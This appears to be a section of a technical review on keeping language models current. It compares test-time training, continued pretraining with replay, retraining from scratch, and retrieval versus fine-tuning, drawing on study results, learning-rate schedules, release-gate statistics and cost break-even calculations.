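perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_t)

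Here p_t is the probability the model gave to the t-th of the question's T tokens. A question with four tokens whose probabilities are 50%, 25%, 50% and 25% has a perplexity of about 2.8.

The method skips questions with a perplexity below e³, or about 20, because the model already predicts them well. It weights the others by 0.1 × perplexity / 20, so a question with a perplexity of 40 gets twice the weight of one with a perplexity of 20. It trains only LoRA matrices, and this preserved the model's maths ability better than training all the weights.

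An older approach trains a model to be more confident in its own output. This reinforces mistakes, and in these tests it often made the answers much worse. On geography questions, it cut Llama3-8B's ROUGE-Lsum, a word-overlap score, from 0.245 to 0.078. Training the model on the questions instead raised the score from 0.245 to 0.321.

Scores also rose in agriculture, medicine and finance for all four models tested. Hu and colleagues describe the gains in these subjects as at least 20%, but two of the 16 results are smaller. Llama2-13B gained 15.9% in finance, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.3% in geography. On the maths problems in GSM8k, where an answer counts only if it matches exactly, three models gained between 0.5 and 4.6 points. Llama3.2-3B gained 13.4 points, rising from 77.6% to 91.0%.

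For most of the subject results, the model trained on all 5,000 questions in a subject before answering any of them, which a live service could not do. When it answered questions as they arrived and updated after every 100, its medical score rose only from 0.127 to 0.134, compared with 0.237 when it trained on all the questions first. Its financial score rose from 0.233 to 0.246, compared with 0.324. Part of the difference arises because the model answers the earliest questions before it has learned much. In agriculture, however, the score was higher in the live setting.

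Selecting questions saved little computation at first. It reduced the number of backward passes, the compute-intensive step that calculates weight changes, from 5,000 to 4,772. The geography score barely changed, rising from 0.319 to 0.321. In the live setting, the method needed only 1,514 passes, because the model soon predicted many questions well enough for the method to skip them. The operator still needs hardware that can train the model as well as run it.

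### Why predicting questions better may not improve answers

Hu and colleagues justify their objective with an approximation. After one small training step of size η on a question x, the log-probability of its correct answer y changes by about

η × (∇ ln p(x) · ∇ ln p(y | x))

Each gradient, written ∇, is the direction in weight space that most increases the quantity after it. If the two directions agree, learning to predict the question also makes the correct answer more probable. In a test of Llama3.1-8B on 400 batches of 50 questions with reference answers, the directions agreed in 98.75% of the batches.

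Agreement across a batch of 50 can hide disagreement on single questions. Training can also make the reference answer more probable without making it the model's answer. For example, if the right name rises from 20% to 30% and the wrong one from 50% to 60%, while all other replies fall from 30% to 10% in total, the model still gives the wrong name.

A model trained a thousand times on the question "Who runs this company?" will predict those words very well without learning who runs it. Training on a question that mentions the former chief executive as if still in office could even strengthen the outdated fact. The model can learn the subject's vocabulary and style from such questions, which may help it use knowledge it already has.

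The higher ROUGE scores may partly reflect style, as in the earlier prompt tests. ChatGPT wrote the medical dialogues used for testing, and the finance set includes general requests such as choosing an outfit for a Halloween party. BLEURT, a score meant to compare meaning, sometimes fell as ROUGE rose. Higher BLEURT scores are better, and Llama3.2-3B's score on geography fell from −0.68 to −0.73.

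The weighting rule is also risky because it would give the most weight to inputs with very high perplexity, which can include random characters, corrupted files and text written to manipulate the model. A service that shares one model among its customers should filter such inputs, or one person's text could affect everyone's answers. SECL, which trains a model's stated confidence during use, has a narrower purpose but also learns from unchecked inputs.

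### Deciding whether to release an update

As with a new prompt, the operator should compare the old and new models on the same labelled examples, none of them from the training data. The sign test uses only the n examples on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, each would win such an example half the time, and the chance that the new one wins at least w of them is

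P = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, for k from w to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n. Suppose two models differ on 20 of 80 examples. If the new model wins 14 of the 20, P is 0.058, and the update passes a test at the 10% level. If it wins 13, P is 0.132 and the update fails. Overall accuracy rises by 10 points in the first case and 7.5 in the second, so on 80 examples even a sizeable gain can fail.

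SHIFT-JEV applies this sign test to two versions of each update, one saved halfway through training and one at the end, using 80 held-out examples from the new task. A version passes if P is below 0.10 and accuracy on older tasks has dropped by no more than 5 points. If neither passes, the old model stays in use. Each version has up to a 10% chance of passing the sign test even if it is no better than the old model, so the chance that at least one passes can approach 20%.

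The gate rejected the control update, which could not help, in all six runs. In a separate test on the bank's requests, it rejected an update trained on 75 labelled examples, which left accuracy at 18.2%. It accepted updates trained on 150 and 300 examples, which raised accuracy to 39.8% and 46.8% and lowered accuracy on familiar tasks by at most half a point.

With the larger model, the gate rejected the update for financial tweets in all three runs, although the held-out gains were 2.5 to 7.5 points. As a result, SHIFT-JEV scored 65.9% on the tweets, while the other methods, which accepted every update, reached 69% to 73%. The gate had too few examples to detect a modest gain. Suppose a new model wins on 12.5% of examples and loses on 7.5%, a true gain of 5 points. With 80 examples, the update would pass less than a third of the time. An 80% chance of passing would require about 350 examples.

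The check on older tasks is even weaker because it began with only 40 familiar examples, so a 5-point drop is a net loss of two answers. A team with more at stake on its existing tasks should use a larger set.

Saeed and colleagues had first tried a gate that allowed training only when tests showed that the data had shifted or accuracy had fallen. It never allowed an update to the smaller model for the customer requests that often fitted no intent, because the model did no worse on them than on familiar data. But training raised accuracy on those requests by 17 to 26 points, and using this gate lowered the final average by 4.6 points. A detected shift or drop in accuracy is a good reason to consider an update, but an operator who waits for one can miss large improvements.

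Editing facts and learning from unlabelled inputs both need the same comparison. For edits, the test set should include rewordings, follow-up questions and unrelated facts. Learning from unlabelled inputs avoids labelling training data, but the operator still needs a few hundred labelled test examples to tell whether the new model is better.

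## Continued pretraining and retraining from scratch

Fine-tuning works from a few hundred labelled examples, and fact editing works from a list of changed facts. When a model has missed a whole year of news, research and software releases, nobody can list everything that changed. A developer can instead train the model to predict the next word in the new text, which is the original training task and needs no labels. Continued pretraining does this with the existing model, while retraining from scratch starts from random weights and uses the old and new text together.

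Continued pretraining takes far less compute than retraining from scratch. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, estimate that the original pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B, on about 15 trillion tokens, took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Training the same model on another 6 billion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/2,500 as many.

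Retraining from scratch lets the developer change the model's size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and leave out data the developer no longer has the right to use. A model given continued pretraining keeps all the earlier choices, and it may forget older material as it learns the new.

### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step. Developers usually raise it from zero over the first few percent of steps, which they call warmup, and then lower it along a cosine curve:

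η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) × (1 + cos(π (t − W) / (T − W)))

Here t is the current step, W is the number of warmup steps and T is the total number of steps. The high rate early on lets the model learn quickly, and the low rate at the end lets the weights settle.

The learning rate is close to its minimum when pretraining ends, so the model learns from new text slowly if training continues at that rate. Raising the rate again, called re-warming, speeds up learning but also moves the weights away from where they had settled, which makes the model forget some of what it had learned.

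The warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids re-warming. The learning rate stays constant for most of training and falls only over the last 10% to 20% of steps. The developer saves a copy of the model just before the rate falls, finishes training and releases the result, and later resumes training from the saved copy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this schedule as the new standard for large-scale pretraining. The schedule does not help someone who downloads only the finished copy of an open model.

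*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) tested a similar schedule, with a constant phase, on a 570-million-parameter model trained on English web text, then computer code, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. The model did better on language benchmarks with this schedule than with a new cosine schedule for each dataset. These shifts are much larger than a year of change in English web pages, so routine updates may benefit less.

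Replaying earlier training data can reduce the forgetting caused by a high learning rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models of 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish, always to the same level of performance. A lower learning rate during the Spanish training preserved more English. With replay, the models could use a high rate without much forgetting, and so reached the target performance in fewer steps.

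### Eleven years of monthly updates

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated the many updates a deployed model needs. They used English pages from 114 monthly crawls in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl, then updated it on each of the 113 later crawls in turn. Each update used about 2.9 billion tokens in the larger runs, which brought total training to 440 billion tokens, and about 1 billion in the smaller runs, which brought it to 220 billion.

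For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one roughly every two years, each on equal amounts of text from every crawl available at the time. The seven models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total. At each date, the comparison uses the most recent model trained by then, as a developer would.

Li and colleagues tested the models on held-out pages from each month. E(i, j) is the logarithm of the perplexity on pages from month j after the model has trained on crawls up to month i. Some months are harder to predict than others, so the researchers subtracted the score of the last retrained model, which had seen text from all 114 crawls:

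R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E_last(j)

The researchers call this difference regret. The values form a matrix with a row for each version of the model and a column for each test month. Values on the diagonal are for current months, those below it are for past months, and those above it are for future months. A regret of 0.08 means perplexity is about 8% higher than the last retrained model's, and a negative regret means it is lower. To save computation, they tested 12 versions of each model, about one per year.

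The best learning rate for the updates was much lower than the one used to train the starting model. The starting model's learning rate had peaked at 0.003, but when each update followed its own cosine schedule, a peak of 0.0001 gave the lowest regret on current months. At 220 billion tokens, raising that peak to 0.001 increased regret from 0.027 to 0.083 on current months and from 0.072 to 0.197 on past months.

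Earlier studies recommended re-warming the learning rate to roughly its original peak. Li and colleagues suspect the advice differs because those studies made only two or three large updates. They also tried lowering the peak with each update, which they call an autoregressive schedule. This schedule reduced regret on past months from 0.072 to 0.058 but raised it on current months from 0.027 to 0.040.

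With a peak learning rate of 0.0001, regret on past months averaged 0.002 over the first ten months and 0.072 over the full period. A schedule that seems harmless when tested on a few updates may therefore still cause a model to forget a good deal of older material after several years.

### How much old text to replay

A replay rule sets how much of each update comes from older crawls. Suppose the update for month 101 uses 2.9 billion tokens. If half must come from the latest crawl, the 100 earlier crawls supply the other 1.45 billion, at 14.5 million each. If all 101 months get equal shares, each contributes about 28.7 million tokens, so the latest month makes up only about 1% of the update. That share shrinks as months accumulate.

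The table gives average regret for different rules in the 220-billion-token runs.

| Share of new text in each update | Past months | Current months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no replay) | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 90% | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.066 |
| Equal shares for all months | 0.023 | 0.074 |

Replaying old text as 10% of the training data cut regret on past months by almost half and barely raised it on current months. Increasing the share of old text from 50% to 90% brought almost no further benefit for past months and made the model noticeably worse on current ones. Li and colleagues recommend about half new text, or slightly more, because the best share depends on the subject.

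Replay also requires keeping the old data, which may be impossible if the developer's right to use it expires. Choosing the old text more carefully might reduce how much is needed. *When to Review* (2026) points out that uniform sampling uses part of the replay budget on examples the model still remembers and misses others it is forgetting. It proposes a scheduler, based on spaced repetition in human learning, that chooses which examples to review at each step.

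### Continual updates against retraining

With 440 billion tokens, the best continual run matched the retrained models on past months and did better on current and future ones. Half of its training text was new, and it used the autoregressive schedule.

| Method | Total tokens | Past months | Current months | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
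| No replay, autoregressive schedule | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Half new text | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new text, autoregressive schedule | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal shares for all months | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Seven retrained models | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Retraining took 2.6 times as much compute as the continual run. Replay did much more to prevent forgetting than elastic weight consolidation, which reduced past regret only to 0.055, or learning without forgetting, which had no effect.

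The continual model had trained on 440 billion tokens by the end, and the last retrained model on 220 billion, so the comparison is not quite equal. When both had trained on 220 billion tokens, the same continual method had a regret of 0.025 on past months and 0.055 on current ones, worse than the retrained models on both. This smaller continual run used less than a fifth of the retrained models' compute, so it may still be worthwhile, but the model learned less per token from updates than from training on all the data together.

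The retrained models were also at a disadvantage on current months because they were up to about two years old when tested. Retraining every month would remove this disadvantage, but doing so for all 114 months under the same plan would take about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the larger continual run. The 113 updates in that run took 4,500 H100 GPU hours, or 40 hours each. On the 64 GPUs that Li and colleagues used, one update would take less than 40 minutes.

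Retraining kept a small lead in general ability. On 22 standard tests, the last retrained model scored 50.6, and the continual models with 440 billion tokens scored 48.8 to 50.1. The 2013 starting model scored 49.9 after training on all the remaining months at once, so some of the gap probably comes from starting with so much text from a single month rather than from updating in sequence.

### Where old text helps and where it hurts

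The best replay share depends on how fast a subject changes and when the useful pages appeared. Li and colleagues measured regret on documentation for two programming libraries, NumPy and PyTorch, and on answers from two question-and-answer forums, Stack Overflow for programming and another for mathematics. The table shows regret on material from around the date of each model.

| Method | NumPy | Mathematics | PyTorch | Stack Overflow |
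|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.070 | 0.030 | −0.002 | 0.045 |
| Half new text | 0.038 | −0.008 | 0.032 | 0.065 |
| Equal shares for all months | 0.038 | −0.025 | 0.119 | 0.087 |
| Seven retrained models | 0.008 | −0.028 | 0.057 | 0.056 |

Replay helped on NumPy and mathematics but hurt on PyTorch and Stack Overflow. PyTorch appeared in 2016, so earlier crawls contain nothing about it, and replaying them leaves less training time for newer text. NumPy is older, and its documentation appeared most often in the early crawls. A model trained without replay got better at NumPy until about 2016 and then gradually forgot it.

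The most useful crawls for mathematics date from before February 2016. The retrained models as a group even did better on mathematics than the last one did, probably because those crawls made up a larger share of the earlier models' training data. Replay may therefore help partly because the old crawls contained more mathematics, and not only because mathematical facts stay true.

No continual method beat retraining on every test. On current NumPy documentation, the lowest regret of any continual method was 0.032, compared with 0.008 for the retrained models. Retraining also did better on past and current answers from a forum about English usage. But a team whose model mainly answers questions about PyTorch would do better with continual updates and little or no replay.

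Models retained general facts without much replay. Li and colleagues measured how well the models predicted proper nouns in Wikipedia passages, including passages that had not changed between versions. Models trained without replay remained competitive, and their performance on a month's passages often peaked years after training on that month's crawl, presumably because later crawls repeated many of the same facts.

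These results all come from measuring how well models predict text. The researchers also built question-answering tests, but their models scored too low for the trends to be clear. A model that gets worse at predicting old web pages may have lost facts, or only the formatting and phrasing typical of those years.

### One update to six existing models

Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining six open models from the OLMo2, Llama and Gemma families, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters and had already trained on trillions of tokens. The new training data were educational web pages from after each model's cutoff. The crawls ran to June 2025. The researchers tested question answering on Daily Oracle, a benchmark built from daily news, and divided its questions into those from before and after each model's cutoff.

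They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. The F1 score for "yes" combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" that the model answers "yes". Always answering "yes" to a balanced set of yes/no questions gives 50% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.33, so a model can raise its macro-F1 by favouring one answer less.

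Macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.043 on questions from after the cutoff and 0.027 on older questions. Five of the six models improved on each set. The average over 13 standard tests of general ability stayed within a percentage point for every model. The largest loss was on CommonsenseQA, where the two OLMo2 models dropped by 6 or 7 points.

The gain varied a lot between models. OLMo2-7B gained 0.09 and Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.01. Öncel and colleagues suggest that a model learns less from new text if it has already been trained on a lot of text for its size. OLMo2-7B had been trained on about 555 tokens per parameter and Llama-3.2-1B on about 7,260. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit this pattern, and with six models the correlation is not statistically significant.

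These averages probably overstate what a developer should expect. The researchers tried two to nine learning rates for most models and reported the best result, apparently chosen on the test questions themselves. When they retrained two models, scores changed by up to 0.015, close to Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 0.02. Part of the improvement came from more balanced answers. Gemma-3-1B's macro-F1 on newer true/false questions rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%.

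It is also unclear how many new facts the models learned. Öncel and colleagues tested them on questions written from pages published after the last training crawl. Macro-F1 still rose by 0.028 on average, almost two-thirds of the gain in the main evaluation. They take this as evidence that the models learned something broader than the content of particular articles, such as a better sense of the period. The models may also have become better at this style of question. However, their advantage over the original models was larger on more recent questions, which suggests that at least some of it came from newer knowledge.

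### Gains that hide losses

An average doesn't show how many individual answers changed. The table gives the percentage of true/false questions on which each model's answer changed from wrong to right (gained) or from right to wrong (lost).

| Model | After cutoff: gained | After cutoff: lost | Before cutoff: gained | Before cutoff: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 25.3% | 13.1% | 26.0% | 9.3% |
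| Gemma-3-1B | 20.6% | 15.6% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| OLMo2-1B | 21.5% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1% | 13.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7% | 11.8% | 7.7% | 10.2% |

OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% of the 4,875 newer questions (roughly 1,230) and from right to wrong on 13.1% (roughly 640), a net gain of 12.2 points. These counts may be imprecise, because the study's separately listed accuracies show a smaller rise for this model, from 54% to 63%.

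Across 191 results from different models, learning rates and datasets, each additional point gained came with a loss of about 0.6 points, and no setting produced large gains with almost no losses. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to models storing facts in overlapping directions in their weights, so that adding a new fact disturbs others.

Guessing could produce much of the same pattern. OLMo2-7B originally got 54% of the newer true/false questions right, barely better than chance. If a model guesses both before and after an update, a quarter of its answers will go from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong without any change in knowledge. Four-option questions are harder to guess correctly, and on those OLMo2-7B gained 11.8% and lost 6.0%, so some of the losses may be real forgetting. An operator can check for forgetting by listing important questions that the old model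 answers reliably and asking each one several times after the update.

### Data, learning rate and LoRA

A small, carefully filtered dataset was enough for these updates. Öncel and colleagues compared training on 6 billion tokens from the pages that scored highest for educational quality with training on a broader set of 40 billion. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-1B did equally well with either, and OLMo2-1B gained only about 0.02 more from the larger set. Training Gemma-3-1B on the smaller set for seven passes had little or no benefit.

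The researchers conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. But the two models they tracked during training stopped improving within the first third of the run, or about 2 billion tokens if the run used the smaller set. If 2 billion tokens are enough, a set of 40 billion cannot add much, whatever its quality. To test the effect of quality, the researchers would also have to train on 6 billion tokens of less carefully filtered text, which they did not do. Their results do support keeping updates short.

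Filtering may become more important as the web changes. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of machine-written text on two large pretraining collections. The estimated share of such text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. However, the collections' own quality scores did not account for long-term changes in the collections.

Removing repeated pages does not always help. When Li and colleagues removed text that had appeared in other recent crawls, regret fell slightly on Wikipedia passages but rose from 0.038 to 0.088 on current NumPy documentation. They suggest that models need the repeated examples to learn rare subjects such as code.

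The learning rate needs testing on each model. Öncel and colleagues recommend about 0.00003 for learning facts, based on nine rates tried with Gemma-3-1B, but their results show this rate does not work for every model. OLMo2-1B improved at 0.000001 but ended slightly below its original score at 0.000026. Llama-3.2-1B got steadily worse as the learning rate rose.

LoRA worked about as well as training all the weights, provided its added matrices were large enough. On newer questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.484 before the update and 0.540 after training all the weights. With LoRA it scored 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. LoRA saved memory but not time, because each training step still runs through the whole model.

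### Why the studies disagree about forgetting

Li and colleagues found replay essential, while Öncel and colleagues found little net forgetting without adding any. The results differ partly because new crawls contain many old pages. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in Öncel and colleagues' crawls were new, though the content at the other addresses may have changed. Training on a new crawl therefore repeats a good deal of older material even when no replay data is deliberately added.

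Repeated pages cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also used Common Crawl and removed duplicates only within each month. The number of updates matters too. A crawl from 2024 may share many pages with one from 2023 but far fewer with one from 2013, and small losses add up over 113 updates. In the TiC-LM runs, forgetting was hardly visible after ten months.

The amount of new text relative to the original training data also differed. In the larger TiC-LM runs, the updates contained three times as much text as the initial training. Öncel and colleagues used 6 billion tokens, equal to 0.3% of Gemma-3-1B's original training data and 0.04% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Training on so little new text is unlikely to erase much of what a model has already learned.

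Finally, the two studies measured different things. Predicting the wording of old pages is more sensitive to changes in style than choosing between answers to a news question. Models without replay also did fairly well on the Wikipedia passages, the TiC-LM test closest to factual knowledge.

Öncel and colleagues ran one small test of repeated updates, training Llama-3.2-3B on text from three successive six-month periods. Its macro-F1 on questions from 2020 to 2023 was 0.536 at the start, then 0.552, 0.550 and 0.535 after the three updates. Forgetting did not build up, but three updates are too few to show whether it would after several years. A developer planning one or two updates can probably manage without replay, which mixes some old text into the training data, but one planning dozens should use it from the beginning.

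### What survives later tuning

Most people use models that developers have tuned further, first on example responses and then on preferences between responses. Öncel and colleagues applied the same tuning to the original and updated versions of two models. The table shows average accuracy on true/false and four-option questions from after the cutoff.

| Model | Example responses only | Example responses, then preferences |
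|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, original | 48% | 48.5% |
| OLMo2-7B, updated | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, updated at a low learning rate | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, updated at a rate ten times higher | 51% | 51% |

Both models kept their gains after fine-tuning on example responses. With preference training, OLMo2-7B kept its gains, but Llama-3.1-8B lost them if the update had used the lower learning rate. The higher rate had made almost no difference to Llama's scores before tuning, so developers may not know an update's value until they test the finished assistant. Two models are too few to show which result is typical.

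Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the base model first and then teaching it to follow instructions, which means repeating the instruction tuning after every update. This is easy if the developer has published the tuning data and method, as the makers of the Tulu 3 collection used here did. Otherwise, the team may end up with an assistant that has newer knowledge but is less capable.

### How often leading developers retrain

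Leading companies publish little about how they update their models, but Anthropic released some figures in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest may have taken more. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

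Most organisations could not reach even a tenth of that limit. At the speed of Li and colleagues' runs, 10²⁶ operations would take about 76 million H100-hours, or about a month on 100,000 H100s. Their seven retrained models took only about 2 × 10²² operations in total, so it is uncertain whether their results hold for the largest models.

A new release does not always involve a new round of pretraining. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, although their scores on a general ability index rose from 130 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had nearly equal losses, while their index scores rose from 127 to 149. Each company may have reused one pretrained model and improved its later training.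 Operators should therefore check a new model's training cutoff rather than assume that a later release has newer knowledge.

Pretraining may now be happening more often. Anthropic's loss curve includes unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The November model's loss was much lower, which suggests substantial new pretraining, but the curve does not show whether Anthropic started from scratch or continued training an earlier model.

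In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes serving customers and running experiments, so the cost of one retraining run remains unknown.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent growth in model ability to better algorithms, not only more compute, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Better algorithms give leading developers a reason besides outdated facts to retrain from scratch, because a model under continued pretraining cannot adopt a new architecture and keeps what it learned from the old data mix. The TiC-LM comparison does not capture this benefit, since its retrained models used the same design and training method throughout the eleven years.

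## Choosing and combining remedies by cost and type of shift

When a language model loses accuracy, its operator can change the prompt, add document retrieval, train the model further or have it answer fewer questions. Most studies compare only variants of a single remedy. Two recent studies tested retrieval and training on the same questions, but their results differ on which gives more correct answers.

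### Retrieval and training on the same questions

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters on events from 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. They split Wikipedia's descriptions of the events into 200-token chunks, then had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two multiple-choice questions with four options each about every chunk. The table shows the models' accuracy; guessing would score 25%.

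| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The retrieval system searched the same event texts that the questions came from, which is easier than searching the open web. Continued pretraining added only 4 to 7 points, but the update was light. The researchers trained LoRA matrices of rank 16 in part of each attention layer, far below the ranks of 128 and 256 that worked well for Öncel and colleagues. Their general settings also cut training sequences to 300 tokens, although the event texts came in pieces of 1,000. If that limit applied here, training left out most of the text.

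The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's questions about the same chunks. A 200-token chunk contains only a few facts, so many test questions probably repeated facts from the training questions. The result therefore does not show how the model would do on an event with no training questions.

The fine-tuned models also chose an option through a new output layer trained for that purpose, while the others had to give the highest probability to the right letter. On QASC, an older set of eight-option science questions, the same kind of training raised Mistral-7B from about 35% to 80%. Many of those facts were probably in its pretraining data, so some of the gain must have come from learning the task.

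The new output layer may instead have learned to spot right answers from their wording, as Paleka and colleagues' small model did on Daily Oracle. Yang and colleagues don't check for this, but they could by training on questions about half of the events and testing on the other half. Accuracy would stay near 80% if the model were relying on wording, and fall towards 28% if the original gain came from stored facts.

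Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, found the opposite order, with retrieval consistently beating fine-tuning even though the training and test questions again came from the same texts. The researchers, most of them at the carmaker BMW, used customer manuals and internal tickets about vehicle faults. GPT-4o wrote as many questions as each text allowed, producing 13,936 training questions on the manuals and 10,704 on the tickets. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval made no detectable difference for Llama-3.3-70B on the manuals or for GPT-4o on the tickets.

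These questions were open-ended, so the models couldn't pick from a list or use cues in the wording of wrong options. That could explain why fine-tuning did so much worse here. The studies also differed in how many times they went through the training data, once or twice for Sturm and colleagues and 20 times for Yang and colleagues. Still, the BMW test more closely resembles the work of an assistant that answers customers in its own words.

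### Counting the time people spend on wrong answers

A cheap system can be expensive if people have to redo its work. Sturm and colleagues start from a measure called cost-of-pass, G / S, where G is the cost of one attempt and S is the chance that it succeeds. At 1 cent an attempt and a 50% success rate, a correct answer costs 2 cents. They then add the cost V of checking each answer and the cost H of having a person find the answer instead:

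expected cost = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

R is the chance that the user tries the system again after a wrong answer. The study sets V at $0.10 and H at $1. If an attempt costs 1 cent and R is 50%, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the cost per solved question from $0.59 to $0.23. At the study's prices, retrieval with GPT-4o cost roughly 1.2 cents per question on the tickets, so even a small gain in accuracy would pay for it.

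Under the formula, a system costs less than H, and so is worth using, only if its accuracy S is greater than (G + V) / H, whatever the value of R. With these prices, that threshold is a little over 10%. On the tickets, a model without retrieval or fine-tuning cost $1.43 per solved question, compared with $1 by hand, so it must have answered no more than about one question in ten correctly.

The calculation assumes that the person checking notices every error and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. Neither assumption is likely to hold when a fact has changed. An outdated returns period looks as plausible as the current one, so the checker may miss it, and the model will probably repeat it on the next attempt. Both assumptions lead the calculation to underestimate the cost of an inaccurate system.

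Sturm and colleagues describe retrieval as the most expensive system to operate, but their prices suggest that this depends on volume. On the manuals, a GPT-4o answer cost about 0.46 cents with retrieval and 0.12 cents after fine-tuning. Training cost about $13, but hosting the fine-tuned model cost $1.70 an hour, or $286 a week, so fine-tuning became cheaper than retrieval only above roughly 88,000 questions a week.

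Volume matters even more for a company that runs its own hardware. The study estimates that Llama-3.3-70B costs $0.38 per million input tokens when the machines are fully used and $6.45 when there are only six simultaneous users.

### When an update pays for itself

If an update has a fixed cost F and retrieval adds c to the cost of each query, the two cost the same after F / c queries. For example, an update that uses eight GPUs for 48 hours at $3 per GPU-hour costs $1,152. The length of the run is illustrative, but the hourly price is realistic. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October.

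This estimate assumes that retrieval adds one file search and 3,250 input tokens to each query. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the search costs $0.0025 and the tokens cost $0.0065 with GPT-6.2 Sol, for a total of $0.009 per query. At that rate, the update breaks even after 128,000 queries. The table shows how much changing one assumption affects this figure.

| Change | Queries to break even |
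|---|---|
| None | 128,000 |
| GPUs at $2.74 an hour | 117,000 |
| GPUs at $3.53 an hour | 151,000 |
| 560 labelled examples at $1 each added to the update | 190,000 |
| Tokens at $0.10 per million instead of $2 | 408,000 |
| Tokens at $0.10 per million and no search fee | 3.5 million |

The lower token price is for GPT-6 Luna, which *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes as a model for routine work. The comparison is only rough because customers cannot update the weights of OpenAI's current models, so a company that wanted to train a model would need an open one and somewhere to run it.

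Measured retrieval costs are often lower than $0.009 a query. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) reports averages of $0.00056 with a very small model and $0.0028 with a larger one. The chatbot was expected to handle under 10,000 queries a month, and at that volume the choice of retrieval method changes the bill by only a few dollars. At 10,000 queries a month, the update above would take over a year to break even, and much of what the model learned from it might be out of date by then.

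The number of passages retrieved affects cost more than the retrieval method does. In *The Commercial Tax* (2026), answering with five passages on GPT-4o-mini cost 5 to 12 cents per 1,000 queries, and using ten passages cost about 1.9 times as much.

These break-even points assume that retrieval and training produce equally good answers. Yang and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B allow a comparison without that assumption. Suppose that all 128,000 queries concern new events and that each method costs $1,152.

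| Method | Gain in accuracy | Extra correct answers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 4.4 points | 5,632 | 20 cents |
| Retrieval | 37.8 points | 48,384 | 2.4 cents |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.7 points | 68,736 | 1.7 cents |

Continued pretraining would match retrieval's cost per extra correct answer after 1.1 million queries. Supervised fine-tuning would match it after only 90,000, not counting the cost of writing its training questions. The choice between retrieval and fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on whether the 81.3% is a fair measure, which there are good reasons to doubt.

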